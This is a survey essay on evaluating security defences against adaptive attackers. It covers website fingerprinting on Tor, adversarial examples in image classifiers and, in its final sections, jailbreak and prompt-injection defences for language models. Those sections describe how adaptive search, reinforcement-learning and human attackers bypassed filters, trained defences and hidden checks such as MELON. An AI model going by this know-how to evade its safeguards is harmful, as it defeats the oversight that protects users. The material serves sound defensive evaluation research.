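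Scrambler cut both attacks to 1% accuracy, the same as blind guessing, while adding 263% more data. The overhead was far higher on slow, unstable connections, where players switch to lower quality and smaller segments but Scrambler still pads each segment to the same minimum size. On the slowest connection tested, it reached 2,364%. The ephemeral blocking defence, which was not tuned for video, held the better attack to 25% accuracy on the fast connection with 134% more data, and to 3% on the slowest with 187% more. Pulls and colleagues used only ordinary training for the video attacks, so the ephemeral results may overstate the protection.

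### The cost curve

The next table again uses the example of a 2-megabyte page that normally takes ten seconds to load over Tor. It uses Pulls and colleagues' average overheads and the most successful of their five attacks after unlimited training.

| Defence | Best attack, unlimited link | Price, unlimited link | Best attack, capped link | Price, capped link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral padding | 94% | 3.2 MB, 10.0 s | 93% | 3.3 MB, 14.4 s |
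| RegulaTor | 78% | 3.8 MB, 10.8 s | 78% | 2.8 MB, 23.3 s |
| Ephemeral blocking | 78% | 4.0 MB, 16.8 s | 76% | 3.6 MB, 22.4 s |
| Tamaraw | 45% | 4.6 MB, 17.3 s | 51% | 4.6 MB, 24.7 s |

On the unlimited link, the first 1.2 megabytes of padding lower the attacker's accuracy by less than four points. RegulaTor lowers it to 78% with another 0.6 megabytes and less than a second of delay, if its settings suit the traffic. Tamaraw lowers it to 45%, but adds 0.8 megabytes and six and a half seconds more than RegulaTor. On the capped link, RegulaTor loses most of its speed advantage, and all three blocking defences more than double the loading time.

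Pushing the attacker's accuracy lower takes still more data and time. At Adaptive Tamaraw's strictest setting in the earlier table, which holds any attacker below 17% accuracy, the page would take about 7 megabytes and 25 seconds. This estimate extends the curve only roughly, because it comes from different traces and the bound assumes that the end of every page is known.

A user can reduce the delay by sending more data. Khajavi and Wang's results for ordinary Tamaraw on a link without a cap range from 67% more data with up to 200% delay to 279% more data with at most 10% delay. The example page would take 3.3 megabytes and up to 30 seconds at the first setting, or 7.6 megabytes and up to 11 seconds at the second. Faster sending also changes which pages end up the same length, so the two settings may not protect equally well.

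## 2014 to 2026: does the laboratory contest describe real users?

Nearly every accuracy figure so far comes from visits that researchers generated with a program. It opened pages from a fixed list, usually one at a time and in a single version of the browser. The attacker then trained and tested on traces from the same period, often from the same connection. If real browsing is harder to classify than these visits, Tor's users were safer than the laboratory scores implied, even without a defence.

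Marc Juarez, Sadia Afroz and colleagues tested this objection in 2014. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) recount in *Online Website Fingerprinting* that the attacks lost significant accuracy when users had a different browser version, connected from another place, visited a site's inner pages or kept several tabs open. Accuracy also fell as the training data aged and as the number of possible sites grew. For example, two tabs can mix the packets of two pages in one stream, and a news site's front page today may have different pictures from the one the attacker trained on last month.

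### Rare visits and false alarms

Even a classifier that works equally well outside the laboratory can raise mostly false alarms if few visits go to monitored sites. Suppose one visit in 1,000 goes to a monitored site, and the attacker detects 95% of those visits while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In 100,000 visits, 100 go to monitored sites, and she detects 95 of them. She also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of her 1,094 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.7%, even though her classifier labels 99% of all visits correctly.

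Better recall barely helps the attacker, since she already catches nearly everything. She would have to cut her false alarm rate below 0.1% for even half of her alarms to be right. However, the base rate depends on whom she watches. It is tiny if she records everyone on a network, but it could be quite high if she already suspects a particular person of reading a particular site.

### A test on genuine traffic

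Cherubin and colleagues wanted to measure an attack on visits by real Tor users. A guard relay does not see the true destinations needed to check the classifier's guesses, so they ran an exit relay, which sees the domain of each site. To protect users, they replaced the domains with irreversible codes and never stored the traces.

Their attack, Triplet Fingerprinting, uses a neural network to turn each trace into a short list of numbers, so that visits to the same site get similar lists. It keeps an average list for each monitored site and assigns a new trace to the site with the nearest average, or to none if all the averages are too far away. After every guess, the exit relay supplied the correct site and the program updated the average. In one week of July 2020, 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites came through the exit relay.

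Accuracy was above 95% with five monitored sites drawn from the 100 most popular on the relay, but fell below 80% with 25 sites and to around 60% with the full set. The attack did much worse on a sample that included less popular sites, missing more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sampled sites that appeared that week. Average accuracy on this sample still looked respectable, mainly because the attack almost always recognised one very common destination. Cherubin and colleagues suspected that these visits were Tor Browser checking for updates.

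In a separate test, they compared training the attack on real visits with training it on visits by an automated browser. They scored it by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect attack. On the most favourable set of five sites, the attack scored 0.52 after training on real visits and 0.03 after training on automated ones. They concluded that an attacker might succeed against a few chosen sites but probably could not monitor many.

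*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) covers 13.9 million circuits recorded through eight exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023. Half of the circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, far too few for a normal web page, so an attacker can discard them. The variety of sites is a bigger problem for her. The circuits led to 1.14 million domains, 80% of which appeared only once, so she cannot hope to train on most of the sites her victims visit.

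### The reply from a guard relay

Shadbeh and colleagues argue that Cherubin and colleagues put their attacker at a disadvantage. Only domains are visible at an exit relay, so the attacker had to treat all the pages of a site as one class, even though their traffic may look very different. For some sites, she had as few as ten examples. She also trained her classifier on traffic at the exit relay but used it at the user's end of the circuit, where the timing and order of the cells are different.

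A real attacker can avoid all three problems by visiting the monitored pages herself. Shadbeh and colleagues ran a guard relay and had automated browsers in Canada, Australia and Britain load just over 100 chosen pages through it. The browsers loaded each page at least 200 times from every location. For the unmonitored traffic, they used visits by real users, without recording addresses or trying to work out the destinations. The full collection has more than 800,000 traces.

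The older Deep Fingerprinting attack did best. It was trained on the Australian visits and tested on the Canadian ones, and reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 at a base rate of 9%, or ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. Robust Fingerprinting, which had beaten many defences in the laboratory, had a recall of only 0.03 because its 44-millisecond time slots were too short for the difference in delay between the two countries, about 150 milliseconds. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained and tested it on visits from both countries, its recall rose to 0.968.

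The attack also worked fairly well without the guard's ability to tell circuits apart. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. But the researchers supplied the start and end time of each monitored page load, and they did not simulate people opening several tabs at once.

### How far a 9% base rate carries

Shadbeh and colleagues chose 9% because it separates good classifiers from bad ones, and they note that precision collapses when monitored visits are much rarer. Their precision figures at two base rates imply that Deep Fingerprinting raised false alarms on about 0.34% of unmonitored visits. The table shows the precision that rate would give at lower base rates. For comparison, it includes the attacker from the earlier example and a more cautious one who detects 75% of monitored visits and wrongly flags 0.05% of unmonitored ones.

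| Share of visits that go to monitored pages | 95% recall, 1% false alarms | Deep Fingerprinting, 92% recall, 0.34% false alarms | 75% recall, 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 73% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 13% |

The cautious attacker is plausible. When Deep Fingerprinting was set to flag about 0.05% of unmonitored visits, the error rate was below 25% for more than 71% of the monitored pages. Training on more background traffic also helps the attacker. When Shadbeh and colleagues increased the number of unmonitored training traces from 2,000 to 20,000 and held recall at 90%, the false alarm rate fell from about 0.8% to 0.2%.

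The bottom row may be the most realistic for mass surveillance of these pages. Shadbeh and colleagues chose pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, and estimated that at most one real visit in 10,000 would go to any of them. At that base rate, about 97% of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms would be false.

The test also differs from real life because all the monitored visits, in both training and testing, came from automated browsers, although the background traffic was genuine. Cherubin and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on automated visits did very badly on real ones, and a test without real monitored visits cannot show whether that problem remains. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that Tor Browser makes its users look alike and deletes their cookies, so a page should load in much the same way for a person as for a program. They add that many sensitive pages, such as guides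 for protesters, are static. Their argument is plausible for someone who opens one such page and waits for it to load, but less so for someone who clicks around a large site.

In *CELLSHIFT* (2026), Jansen tested the attack on real visits to monitored sites as well as real background traffic. He adjusted the timing of the 2023 exit-relay traces to estimate when the same traffic passed the guard. If each of the two hops between guard and exit takes 50 milliseconds, a request that reaches the exit at 1.00 seconds passed the guard at 0.90, and a reply that leaves the exit at 1.20 seconds reaches the guard at 1.30. He also made several versions of each training trace with different delays, so that the classifier would not depend on one network's speed.

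Jansen then trained a separate Deep Fingerprinting classifier for each of 200 popular sites, using one week of traffic, and tested it on the following six weeks at the sites' natural base rates. The median recall was 0.66 and the median precision 0.21. If the attacker accepted a recall as low as 0.2, the median precision could reach 0.49. These were among the most visited sites on Tor, so their base rates were higher than those of most sensitive sites, which made the attack easier. But the classifiers had to recognise whole domains, which made it harder, and Shadbeh and colleagues object to that requirement.

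The two results concern somewhat different tasks. An attacker can probably recognise a clean load of a specific page that she has visited many times herself, but recognising any visit to a site, whatever the user does there, is much harder.

### Conflux, an accidental defence

Tor has since introduced Conflux, which splits a user's traffic over two circuits to avoid congestion. The circuits share an exit but normally have different guards, so each guard sees only part of a page load. Conflux offers no protection against the user's internet provider, which still sees both parts.

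Deep Fingerprinting was much less effective against Conflux when the guard had no speed advantage. In the test between Australia and Canada, its F1 score was 0.379, compared with 0.939 in the earlier data. Conflux did this without dummy packets, although Tor's developers had not designed it to prevent fingerprinting.

But Conflux sends more traffic over whichever circuit responds faster, so an attacker with a fast guard can see more of it. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated such a guard by adding 128 milliseconds to the round trip through every other guard. The median share of a page load that the malicious guard saw rose from about 42% to 76%, and it more often saw the beginning, which reveals the most. Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.522 to 0.881, with false alarms held at 0.5%. An attacker could get this speed advantage by running a guard close to the people she wants to watch.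 Conflux therefore protects users only as long as the hostile relay is not the fast one, and a scheduler that gave less weight to speed would lose some of the benefit for which Tor adopted Conflux.

### How quickly an attack goes stale

Websites, browsers and networks change over time. In the worst failure, Fung and colleagues trained a copy of Deep Fingerprinting on the original study's traces and tested it on traffic from 2026. It was right 1.24% of the time, against 1.05% for blind guessing. But the new traces differed in more than age, because Fung and colleagues had estimated Tor cells from the sizes of network packets. This made 28.8% of the cells outgoing, compared with 15.5% in the original traces. Even when they trained the model on the new traces, it was only 48% accurate.

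More controlled tests show a slower decline. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained eleven attacks on traffic from the start of a collection that ran from March 2024 to July 2025. On later traffic from the same 102 sites, the best attack was right 69% of the time and the worst 37%. Shadbeh and colleagues found that Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 0.955 to 0.673 over six months. Its precision at a 9% base rate fell less, from 0.989 to 0.857, so the ageing attack mostly missed visits rather than wrongly flagging people.

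The simplest remedy is to collect new training data. In Shadbeh and colleagues' tests, 70 visits per page were enough for Deep Fingerprinting to detect 90% of monitored visits, with 0.5% false alarms. For 100 pages that means 7,000 visits, which a single browser could make in under four days at 45 seconds each.

An attacker can also adapt without knowing which sites her victims visited. Proteus, the method Deng, Zhang and colleagues present in *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift*, starts with a trained classifier and a batch of recent, unlabelled traces. It first adjusts the classifier to represent the new traces similarly to the old ones. It then trains the classifier to give more decisive answers. Finally, it treats the most confident answers as correct labels and trains the classifier on them.

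The table shows how this affected Robust Fingerprinting on 102 monitored sites. The figures are F1 scores.

| What changed after training | Without adaptation | With Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| 270 days passed | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| User in Germany, training data from Singapore | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| User in Britain, training data from Singapore | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| User visited inner pages, training data from home pages | 0.45 | 0.55 |

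Adaptation recovered most of the performance lost to age and distance but little of that lost to unfamiliar pages. This fits the earlier contrast between recognising a page and recognising a site. The method also had an easier task than it would in practice, because all the unlabelled traces came from monitored sites. Most of a real user's traffic would come from other sites, so the classifier might learn from its own false alarms.

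Age gives old traffic some lasting protection, because an attacker who starts today with a recording from 2024 can't easily train on the pages as they were then. But this doesn't stop an eavesdropper who visited those pages at the time and kept the traces.

### What Tor has deployed

Tor has not put any of the defences from the earlier sections into general use for web browsing, although a commercial VPN has deployed a defence of its own. Jansen, writing in 2026, still treats deployment as something that may eventually happen. In 2019 Tor added a circuit-padding framework modelled on WTF-PAD, but first used it to disguise connections to onion services (sites hosted inside Tor) rather than to hide which page a user loads.

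The oldest reason for this caution is the overhead that defences add, and the developers are reluctant to delay real packets, which rules out the defences that have held up best. Another reason is doubt about the threat. Mike Perry, a Tor developer, published a critique of the attacks on the project's blog in 2013, and Cherubin and colleagues cite it among the works that found the attacks' assumptions impractical. Cherubin and colleagues hoped their own results would help Tor's developers decide how urgently they needed a defence, and suggested that simpler defences might be enough in the real world.

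Since Tor had no such defence in place, the difficulty of the attack in the real world was mainly what protected users from fingerprinting. An attacker can easily overcome some of that difficulty. Training on several connections removes the mismatch between networks, and a few days of automated browsing replaces out-of-date training data. The low base rate protects users for longer, because it depends on how people browse rather than on how recently the attacker trained. But it also protects them less as false alarms become rarer, and there is no theorem that limits how rare they can get.

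When monitored visits are rare, even a low-overhead defence could greatly reduce an attack's precision by raising its false-alarm rate. If padding raised Deep Fingerprinting's false-alarm rate from 0.34% to 1% and left its recall near 90%, precision at one monitored visit in 1,000 would fall from 21% to about 8%. That would make mass surveillance considerably less useful, even though the attack would still perform very well in a closed-world test.

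The same padding would barely protect a person already under suspicion. If half of her visits were to the monitored page, 99% of the alarms would still be correct. Even if she visited it less often, an attacker could watch her through the same guard for months and look for repeated alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.34% produces only three or four alarms in 1,000 visits to other pages. If those were scattered over 100 monitored pages, nine alarms for one page would stand out. The attacker could still be wrong if she often visited an unmonitored page that resembled a monitored one, because that page could set off the same alarm every time.

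## 2013 to 2026: how testing against adaptive attackers became the standard

A fingerprinting defence usually looks best in its first test, before anyone has trained an attack against it. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in image classification, where researchers wholly or partly defeated 31 defences in four papers from 2016 to 2020. Most of those defences had done well in their designers' own tests. Largely because of these failures, machine-learning researchers came to expect new defences to be tested against adaptive attackers.

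### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for slightly altered images that fool a classifier. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong answer l:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

Such a search usually follows the gradient, which shows how quickly the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker changes every pixel's brightness a little in the direction that helps her, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

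Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large cut accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different images. An attacker can therefore often search for such images using a substitute network she has trained herself.

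### How 31 defences failed

An early defence called defensive distillation trains two networks in turn. The first learns from ordinary labels, such as "cat". The second learns from the first one's probabilities, such as 80% cat and 15% dog, which was meant to remove blind spots. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then wrote three new attacks that succeeded on every image.

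Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know there was a detector. An attacker who knew everything about the detector could get past all ten. Against this attacker, five added no protection, three added very little, and two helped only on simple images.

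One of these detectors, a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of the attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who did know could treat "adversarial" as one more class to avoid, and then succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger than before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked mainly by spoiling the gradient. This stops a search that follows the gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist and can be found in other ways. The table shows how Athalye and colleagues found them.

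| What spoiled the gradient | How the attack got round it |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient, such as cleaning up the image | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of repeated calculations | Rewrite the problem so that the search avoids the chain |

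These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. For example, an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they also selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and bypassed every one. All the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

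One of the thirteen defences replaced part of the network with a function that jumps abruptly, so the gradient at one point gave no useful information about points even a tiny distance away. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at every step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Another defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. It detected none after Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed steady under noise.

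Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences, but no single attack worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This makes a testing standard hard to write, because requiring an adaptive attack does not ensure that the tester does it well.

Later defences have failed in similar ways. Diffusion purification uses an image-generating model to clean up each image before it is classified. Its apparent protection collapsed in 2025, when testers calculated the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples (Talluri, 2026, *Auto-ART*). In the same year, Nasr and colleagues got similar results with twelve defences for language models.

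### Adversarial training

One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break was adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made specifically against it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that set out the modern version, treats training as a contest between two searches:

find the network that minimises the average, over all images, of the largest error any allowed change can cause

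A traffic defender faces the same problem when she prepares for the best possible attacker. At each step of training, an attack searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly.

Training on adversarial examples at first took too much computing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) called an earlier version impractical because every example needed a computationally intensive search. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used seven attack steps per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so it needed roughly eight passes through the network for every one in ordinary training.

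The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under the strongest attack in the paper was 45.8%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, so the original claim held up.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack on this test was 75.28% by July 2026. The same network was right 93.6% of the time on unaltered photographs, so an attacker could still cut its accuracy by 18 points with changes that are hard to see. The best undefended network was right 99.5% of the time on unaltered photographs. Even without an attack, defended networks for this test were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100,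 which has 100 classes.

Even the 75.28% may be too high. It comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defences with it, accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But a later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Talluri also describes a study that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 networks. Accuracy against the most damaging attack for each network was below random guessing.

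Adversarial training has therefore proved fairly durable against one narrow kind of attack, but its protection would be too weak for many uses.

### Certified smoothing

Certified smoothing comes with a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote by much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a change the vote can withstand:

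R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever attack produced it. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

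The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Provable accuracy is the approximate share of images that the classifier gets right and would still get right after any change of the given size. An undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used was right 78% of the time.

| Size of change | Provable accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
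| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise protects against larger changes but makes the image harder to recognise. The proof also takes a lot of computing, because the defender can only estimate the probabilities by running the classifier many times. If σ is 0.5 and all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that the true probability is at least 93%, which gives R = 0.75. If all the copies still agree, 1,000 copies give R = 1.23 and 10,000 give R = 1.60.

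Like Tamaraw's limit on an eavesdropper's accuracy, this guarantee covers future attackers as long as its assumptions hold. It does not cover changes larger than the proof allows, and rotating a photograph slightly may alter thousands of pixels by more than that.

### What a convincing test reports

Researchers testing a defence should state what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside a model, those who see its scores for each possible output, and those who see only the final output. What the attacker knows about the situation also matters. In *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of prompt injection, the attacker knows what the user has asked the system to do.

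Testers should also report how long the attacker searched and how many attempts it made on the target. One attempt may take much more computing than another, so Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers that use the same amount of computing. Including training time, their own method took 0.6 seconds per attempt on a graphics processor, while the three rival methods took 2.9 to 14.5 seconds.

The results should appear as a curve of attack success against the attacker's budget, because a single figure can hide differences between defences. For example, two defences might each let through 20% of attacks after 100 attempts. If one curve has been flat since the tenth attempt and the other is still rising, the first defence is probably much stronger.

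Even a long search can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. That share fell to 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. They therefore recommend reporting how many kinds of attack the tester tried and how many worked.

Testers should also disclose any shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) explains that it used only a quarter of the test images because each adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. Its accuracy figures were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard.

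Evaluations of a defence should report its harm to ordinary use alongside the protection it gives. On colour photographs, the detectors with a separate category for adversarial examples could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary images. Bunzel points out that papers usually give a defended network's accuracy on ordinary inputs but not that of an undefended one. A reader who sees 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Evaluations should also report how much computing a defence needs. One version of the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke had to process thousands of noisy copies to classify a single image.

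### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, as in the earlier example of the jailbreaker. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with the number of attempts.

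| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker who can make ten times as many attempts cancels out a tenfold improvement in the defence.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a defence blocks every attack on 90% of forbidden requests, but attacks on the other 10% succeed one time in ten. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time, and further attempts barely help. But an attacker who learns from her failures may do better on her fiftieth attempt than on her first. Testers therefore need to measure how success changes with the number of attempts, because they cannot reliably calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt.

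Bans reduce k by cutting off attackers who fail. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q, the chance that an account succeeds before its owner loses it is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 1% and q = 10%, the attacker's chance is 9.2%, however long she meant to continue. But if she can open ten accounts, her chance rises to 62%, so how well a ban protects depends on how well the company can stop people from coming back.

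A rate limit only spreads the attempts out. At ten a day, 100 attempts take ten days, which matters only if the attacker is in a hurry. Neither measure affects searches on a copy of the system. An attacker who has a copy can make thousands of attempts in private and send only the most promising to the real target.

### How much the attacker should be able to spend

Nasr and colleagues tested defences with a large computing budget, and Pulls and colleagues with unlimited training, to find out whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. Passing this kind of test is strong evidence for a defence. But few learned defences pass, and a result of "broken" doesn't show whether breaking the defence took an afternoon or several months of expert work.

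A company choosing between two imperfect defences needs to know how hard each would be to beat, so a test should give the attacker a realistic budget. Real attackers also rarely know how the target is set up, and every failed attempt could expose them. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out these limits, and say that their success rates therefore do not estimate the risk outside the laboratory.

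A test with a fixed compute budget is weak because it covers only the attacks the tester knows. The designers of the defence with abrupt jumps had run standard attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps and still made no reliable progress. Their successful attack used about two million gradient calculations per image, and they published the code. Before that, a tester might have concluded that no realistic amount of computation would beat the defence. The computation used by the most efficient known attack is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and a new paper can lower it.

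A curve of attack success against the attacker's budget can show what a casual attacker could achieve with a small budget and, if the tester extends it far enough, whether the defence eventually fails.

### When the price of an attack falls

Even if nobody finds a better method, an attack that relies on AI gets cheaper as AI does. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 of AI use today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

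The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. At the slower rate, the same attack would cost about $2,100 after one year and $450 after two. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

These figures apply to benchmark questions, and finding a way past a defence may be a different kind of task. They also leave out human labour. If most of the $10,000 pays for an expert's time, cheaper AI won't reduce that sum much until a model can do the expert's work.

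Defenders' costs fall too. If its costs fell at Epoch's average rate, a company that uses an AI model to check every request could do about 13 times as much checking for the same money after a year. The defence would still weaken if 13 times as many attempts helped the attacker more than the extra checking helped the defender.

Defenders against traffic analysis are in a worse position. An eavesdropper spends mainly on computing, while Tamaraw, a constant-rate defence, adds data and delay. Cheaper computing lets the eavesdropper train a model for longer but doesn't make pages load faster under such a defence.

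## 2023 to 2026: most jailbreak and injection defences repeat the pattern

By 2023, researchers had learned from work on image classifiers to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it. But most designers of language-model defences still tested them with fixed collections of old jailbreaks and injections, or with a general-purpose attack program that they didn't adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers did ten years earlier. They attacked twelve of these defences with more effort and broke most of them, much as earlier attackers had broken WTF-PAD.

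### What each kind of defence assumes

The simplest defences only add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's request from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses a search program to find text that makes the model refuse known attacks. All three rely on the model giving the defender's words more weight than the attacker's, although both reach it in one stream of text.

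Other designers train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injections. The designers assume that what the model learns will carry over to attacks that look different from the examples.

A filter is a separate program, usually a small classifier, that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it classes as attacks. This works only if attacks differ from ordinary text in ways the classifier can learn.

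A fourth group relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the text. MELON is for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email. It runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from outside text that the agent read.

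*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all four kinds of injection defence share a weakness. These defences judge the outside text or its effects on the model, and the attacker writes that text, so she can keep rewording it until it passes. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change.

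### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test where they could. For jailbreaks they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For most of the injection defences they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings, and some of the material it reads contains an injection.

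They chose whichever of four attackers seemed likeliest to beat each defence:

- The gradient attacker works as it does on images, but less reliably. A pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again. Training then makes its more successful proposals more likely. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each case.
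- The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and a language model rewrites the promising ones. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- The human attackers were over 500 people in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the success of the automated attacks. The AgentDojo figures are for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash marks defences tested on other benchmarks, where AgentDojo's fixed attack does not apply.

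| Family | Defence | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Added text | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | Search |
| Added text | RPO | – | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | Search |
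| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | Search |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | Search |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | – | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) | Reinforcement learning |
| Hidden check | MELON | 0% | 89% | Search |

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the search succeeded in every case, so Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching hardly helped. PIGuard did best, but it also blocked much of what the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

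MELON's hidden check gave little protection even while it stayed hidden. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, because some of its attempts happened to work only in the run with the real request. When the attacker could read MELON's paper and code, success rose to 95%. We would expect this from Kerckhoffs's principle, since the hidden check was part of the design.

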